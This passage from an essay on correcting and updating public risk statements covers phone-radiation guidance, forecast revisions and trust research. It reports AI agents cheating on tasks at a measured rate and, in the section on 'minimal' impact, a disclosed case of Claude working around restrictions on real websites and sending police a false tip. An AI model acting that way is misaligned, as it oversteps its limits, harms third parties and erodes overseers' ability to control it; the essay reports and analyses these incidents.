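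Before publishing, the agency should test how people who use the best model respond to its low figure. Some may read 0.8% as "never" and stop checking. But 0.8% is about one run in 125, and if runs were independent, an agent that cheated at that rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. If test readers don't realize this, the warning should say "about one run in 125" instead of "0.8%", and add that people who use agents every day should keep checking whichever model they have.

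## Correcting and updating what has been said

A warning that quotes this month's cheating rates for AI agents will be out of date once developers release new models. The publisher then has to replace it, and some people who remember the old version will conclude that the publisher never knew the facts. American health officials faced this problem with mobile phones in 2026 and made it harder for themselves.

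### The missing FDA pages

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website used to say that the "weight of scientific evidence" had not linked radio waves from phones "with any health problems", according to Advisory Board's *Health policy roundup* (2026). In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FDA had taken such pages down. On 15 January a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, announced a study of electromagnetic radiation and health. He said the FDA had removed "old conclusions" while HHS looked for gaps in knowledge, especially about new technologies. President Trump's Make America Healthy Again Commission had asked for the study. HHS did not name the study's leaders or give a timeline.

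An old conclusion may still be correct, so age alone is a poor reason to withdraw it. Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe* notes that the administration offered no new evidence. The newest evidence, a Japanese rat study that found no reproducible effect on cancer, had appeared three days before the announcement, according to Microwave News.

Federal advice that month was confusing, and readers could not tell whether the FDA had changed its position. The National Cancer Institute still told readers that phones did not seem to cause cancer, as KSL's *Health Department to launch study on cellphone radiation, spokesman says* reports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets the exposure limits, still said there was no proven link and referred readers to FDA pages that no longer existed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK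 Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026). Old FDA links led to a general page about the agency's role. Yet the FDA had kept another consumer page with the reassuring message, according to Wireless Estimator's *Kennedy’s RF inquiry raises questions, but little immediate concern for wireless sector*.

Many people suspected that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had already made up his mind. Kennedy had represented people who blamed phones for their brain tumours, and until 2023 had chaired Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against wireless radiation and vaccines. In an interview the day after HHS announced the study, Kennedy called electromagnetic radiation "a major health concern" and cited more than 10,000 studies of ill effects. Simione (2026), a resident who wrote to officials in Yorktown, New York, attached that interview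 and a Children's Health Defense article in which the group's Miriam Eckenfels praised "very strong steps in the right direction".

Joel Moskowitz, a critic of the exposure limits who had objected to the Japanese and Korean rat studies, declined an invitation to help with the review because he disagreed with Kennedy over vaccines and other matters. Moskowitz thought the administration was only trying to "kick the can down the road". The wireless industry's trade group told Fox News that there was no credible evidence of harm.

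Reason's *Do Cellphones Cause Cancer?* (2026) accused HHS of suppressing FDA data. The accusation goes too far, because the FDA removed its summary of the evidence, while the studies remained in the journals. But when an agency deletes a conclusion without properly explaining why, it makes such accusations more likely.

The FDA had a reasonable case for revising the old text, because "any health problems" was too broad once the WHO's reviewers had rated the animal evidence on male fertility as strong. The agency could have narrowed the claim and kept the part about brain cancer.

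Children's Health Defense had itself won a case against the FCC in 2021. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained its decision to keep its old limits, at least for harms other than cancer. The judges took no side on the science, but wrote that "we cannot supply reasoning in the agency's stead". The same complaint applies to a department that withdraws a reassurance with a single sentence of explanation.

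### Asking the public for stories

In April the NIH's *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026) invited researchers to propose studies of weak radiation, including its uses in treatment. The notice gave its posting date and an expiry date two years later. On 17 September HHS (2026) asked the public and experts for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields. People had until 21 October to reply, according to J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026). The request set no new limits and did not declare wireless technology unsafe.

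HHS wanted research and personal accounts from people who believed fields had harmed them. The accounts were to cover the suspected source, the length of exposure, their symptoms, and whether they felt better after reducing the exposure. Kenneth Foster, an emeritus professor of bioengineering at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the request to produce alarming anecdotes that reveal almost nothing about hidden harm. He told Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, that a health agency would normally review all the evidence systematically. Kennedy had announced the initiative at a Children's Health Defense conference, where he also promised to investigate "chemtrails."

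Foster is right that the stories can't show whether radio waves cause illness. If 1.5% of American adults believe they are sensitive to electromagnetic fields, the share researchers found in Sweden in 1997, that is about four million people. If one in a hundred of them wrote in, HHS would receive 40,000 sincere accounts of illness, even if radio waves had caused none of the illnesses. People who feel fine near a router have no reason to write. The question about feeling better has the same flaw as an open provocation test, because people know when they have switched the router off.

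Stories can still suggest what to study, as reports of drug side effects do. But HHS should say that it will use them only for this, or it will disappoint either the people who wrote in or the scientists who read the result. Campaigners already expect more. On 2 November Targeted News Service listed a letter from California for Safe Technology that urged HHS to update the limits and recognise an "EMR syndrome".

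### Revisions that people could see coming

ICNIRP published a draft of its new guidelines in July 2018 and took comments for three months. The final version replaced the 1998 guidelines in March 2020, and ICNIRP published a list of the differences between the two with it. For example, ICNIRP now averages whole-body exposure over 30 minutes instead of six, because the body's core warms more slowly than a small piece of tissue.

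Sweden's radiation safety authority uses a simpler method. It publishes a numbered review of new research roughly once a year, even when nothing dramatic has happened. Eight named scientists from six countries wrote the twentieth, *Recent Research on electromagnetic fields and Health Risk* (Huss, Poulsen and colleagues, 2026).

| | FDA pages, 2026 | ICNIRP limits, 2018–2020 | Swedish reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
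| Notice | None reported | Draft 20 months earlier | Regular series |
| Reasons | One sentence from a spokesman | Technical explanation and list of changes | Discussion of the new studies |
| Old text | Replaced by a general page; outside archives kept a copy | Still online | Earlier reviews still online |
| Next review | No timeline | No fixed date | Next report in the series |

One advantage of reviewing the evidence every year is that a new review is not itself news. People reasonably wonder what an agency has found when it suddenly reopens a question after years of silence, and IARC's long-postponed review of radio waves will probably have this problem.

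Good procedure doesn't guarantee agreement. Héroux and other critics rejected ICNIRP's 2020 limits as firmly as the old ones. Nobody has measured whether the FDA lost more trust than ICNIRP or the Swedish authority, and the three had somewhat different jobs. The open procedures do let doubters check what changed.

### What a reversal does to trust

The Covid-19 pandemic let psychologists study reversals in official advice, such as the changing advice on masks. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, first had 300 people in Canada and the United States read a description of official guidance that stressed either how it had changed or how consistent it had been. Those who read about the changes thought less of scientists and health authorities. The Canadians among them were also less willing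 to download a contact-tracing app, but the Americans were not.

A second study, with 1,399 people, added a short forewarning that guidance might change as scientists learned more. As before, stressing the changes lowered people's opinion of the authorities and their willingness to take precautions, but not among those who got the forewarning.

This is encouraging, but the participants saw the warning and the change within one short study. Real readers may see the change months after the warning, and have forgotten the warning by then. The warning therefore needs to be part of the statement that people save or share, not a separate notice.

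Admitting doubt at the start may also help preserve trust when a statement later has to be corrected. *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 800 people in which a finding was later overturned. Participants lost less trust in the communicator if the original statement had described the finding as uncertain. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports a compatible result from five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty of Covid-19 projections could win support at first, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science.

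Officials who admit uncertainty lose a little trust now, as van der Bles and colleagues found, but keep some later if the statement turns out to be wrong. If it turns out to be right, they have lost that trust for nothing. Admitting uncertainty therefore seems worthwhile for claims that have a fair chance of changing, as most claims about AI do, but less so for claims that will almost certainly stand. A health agency that wrote "this may change" beside its advice on smoking would only give smokers an excuse to put off quitting.

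Admitting a mistake is harder than updating a finding, because the change can't be attributed to new evidence. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) describe two studies with about 700 people. Researchers who criticised their own earlier work, or promised to reform their methods, seemed more trustworthy than researchers who did neither. The plant managers in Eiser and White's study also lost much less trust when they admitted a mistake than when they hid it.

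But most of these participants were judging strangers in a story. They had not had to keep a child home from school or sell a house near a mast because of the old advice. People who lost something because of a mistake may want more than candour, and an institution that caused the loss should expect to discuss it.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at nearly everything. The title looked like a firm prediction, although several of the group's members thought a later date more likely. In December 2025 the group released a new model and moved its estimate for the full automation of coding back by several years, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The *Guardian* reported that a leading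 expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

On 10 November 2026 the group revised its forecasts sharply in the other direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The contributors also put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

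Both changes in the forecast came from the group's view of how much AI speeds up AI research. The group lowered its estimate of this effect in 2025, then found signs in 2026 that the effect was larger. Readers who know this can follow the dispute by asking how good the new estimate is, while those who see only the dates learn that the experts said soon, then later, then sooner. The new estimate concerns one laboratory, so evidence from a second would matter a great deal.

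Nextgov/FCW (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also changed its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. This is some support, though forecasters who read the same news and each other's work do not form their estimates independently.

People also expect a forecast that has risen to keep rising, as Hohle and Teigen found in *Forecasting forecasts* (2015). A reader who sees a forecast date move from 2031 to 2028 may expect it to move to 2026 next. A careful forecaster's revisions should not be predictable in this way, because each forecast should already include every change the forecaster can foresee.

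Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and thinks next year's evidence will move the estimate to either 80% or 40%. If the two are equally likely, their average is 60%, and the forecast is sound. If the forecaster thinks the rise is three times as likely as the fall, the average is 70%, which is the right forecast today.

People who respond to evidence can be expected to revise their estimates in both directions, so such revisions are not in themselves a sign of incompetence. It is still fair to criticize large swings. If an estimated date moves by several years and then back within twelve months, the original range was probably too narrow. An update should print the old range beside the new one, so that readers can see whether the new estimate fell inside the old one.

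### From "hoax" to guardrails

Political leaders change what they say without issuing an update. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The Associated Press headline, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, was broader than what he said. The *Washington Examiner* reported that three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence.

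In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters headlined this *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg took its headline from the second part, *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

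The statements are more consistent than a newspaper report of a reversal would suggest. Someone can think extinction is a fantasy and still want guardrails against fraud or cyberattacks. The condition Trump attached was about China, which suggests he was thinking about the drawbacks of rules at least as much as the size of the danger. The clearest change is in tone and willingness to act. Midterm elections fell in the same weeks, with AI a prominent issue, so political pressure may explain some of the change, though the public record doesn't show how much.

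Reactions were split, since people who want strict rules could quote the remark about guardrails and people who want none could quote the one about robust regulation. A communicator who reports such a shift should date each statement and name the risk it was about. "Trump no longer thinks AI is dangerous" and "Trump now accepts that AI could end humanity" are both unsupported. It would be defensible to say that Trump dismissed the fear of extinction in September, and that by November he accepted some guardrails while opposing robust regulation.

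Officials who work for such a leader have a harder task. If they had repeated "hoax" on an agency's website in September, they would have had to explain the guardrails in November. An agency that bases its text on evidence and includes the dates doesn't need to rewrite it when the leader's tone changes.

### "Minimal" impact

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

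In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (*Fortune*, 2026).

Both descriptions can be true. Anthropic was describing the damage, which does seem to have been small, while the police were objecting to how long the company took to notice and tell them. The small damage was partly luck, because a spam filter, not Anthropic, seems to have kept this tip from wasting a detective's time, and the next recipient might have no filter.

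If the company needs about two months to find an incident, a report published in early October may miss much of what happened after early August, so its count is a minimum for the recent period. A special search of the records could shorten that gap, but readers need to know which dates the search covered.

"Minimal" is also a poor word for a company to use about its own incident. People expect a company to play down its mistakes, and the word gives them the company's judgement instead of the facts. A better summary would be that a model sent the police a false tip, that the police system treated it as spam, and that the company took two months to detect and report it. The summary should give separate dates for when the incident happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the company told the people affected, because slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies.

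Anthropic was right to publish the incidents, describe a change in practice, and admit that the models had evaded restrictions, which is more damaging to its reputation than a random error. The experiments on admitted error suggest that this should reduce trust less than concealment would, but they offer little guidance on how much credit people give for a late admission.

### A template for an update

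In each of these cases, something readers needed to judge the change was missing or hard to find. The five parts below fit on one page. The phone column is a version the FDA could have published in January 2026, and the other column updates a public guide to AI agents.

| Part | Phones and health | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The old claim, with its date and a link to the full text | Until this month we stated that evidence had not linked phones with any health problem. | In 2025 we wrote that most alarming stories about AI models came from staged tests. |
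| The new claim | Studies of phone users still show no overall increase in brain cancer. In animals, strong exposure may harm male fertility. Evidence in people is too poor to tell. | AI models have also taken unintended actions on real websites. |
| What changed | Reviews for the WHO covered more illnesses. Two new studies did not confirm the rat tumours reported in 2018. | In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed such actions, including a false tip to the police. |
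| What did not change | The legal exposure limits. A small risk for the heaviest callers remains possible. | Staged tests still do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. |
| What would change it again | A sound study that measures heavy callers' phone use directly. We will review this page by January 2027. | Incident counts from several developers, with the number of tasks their agents ran. We will review this page by March 2027. |

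The update should go wherever the old claim went. If a leaflet reached every household, an unannounced edit to a website is not enough to correct it. The old text should stay available, clearly labelled as out of date, because people who kept a copy will otherwise suspect that somebody hid it.

The third part must distinguish new evidence from the publisher's own error. "New evidence has emerged" is true of the rat studies, but it would have been evasive in Hao's correction about the Chilean data centre, where the honest explanation was "We confused litres with cubic metres."
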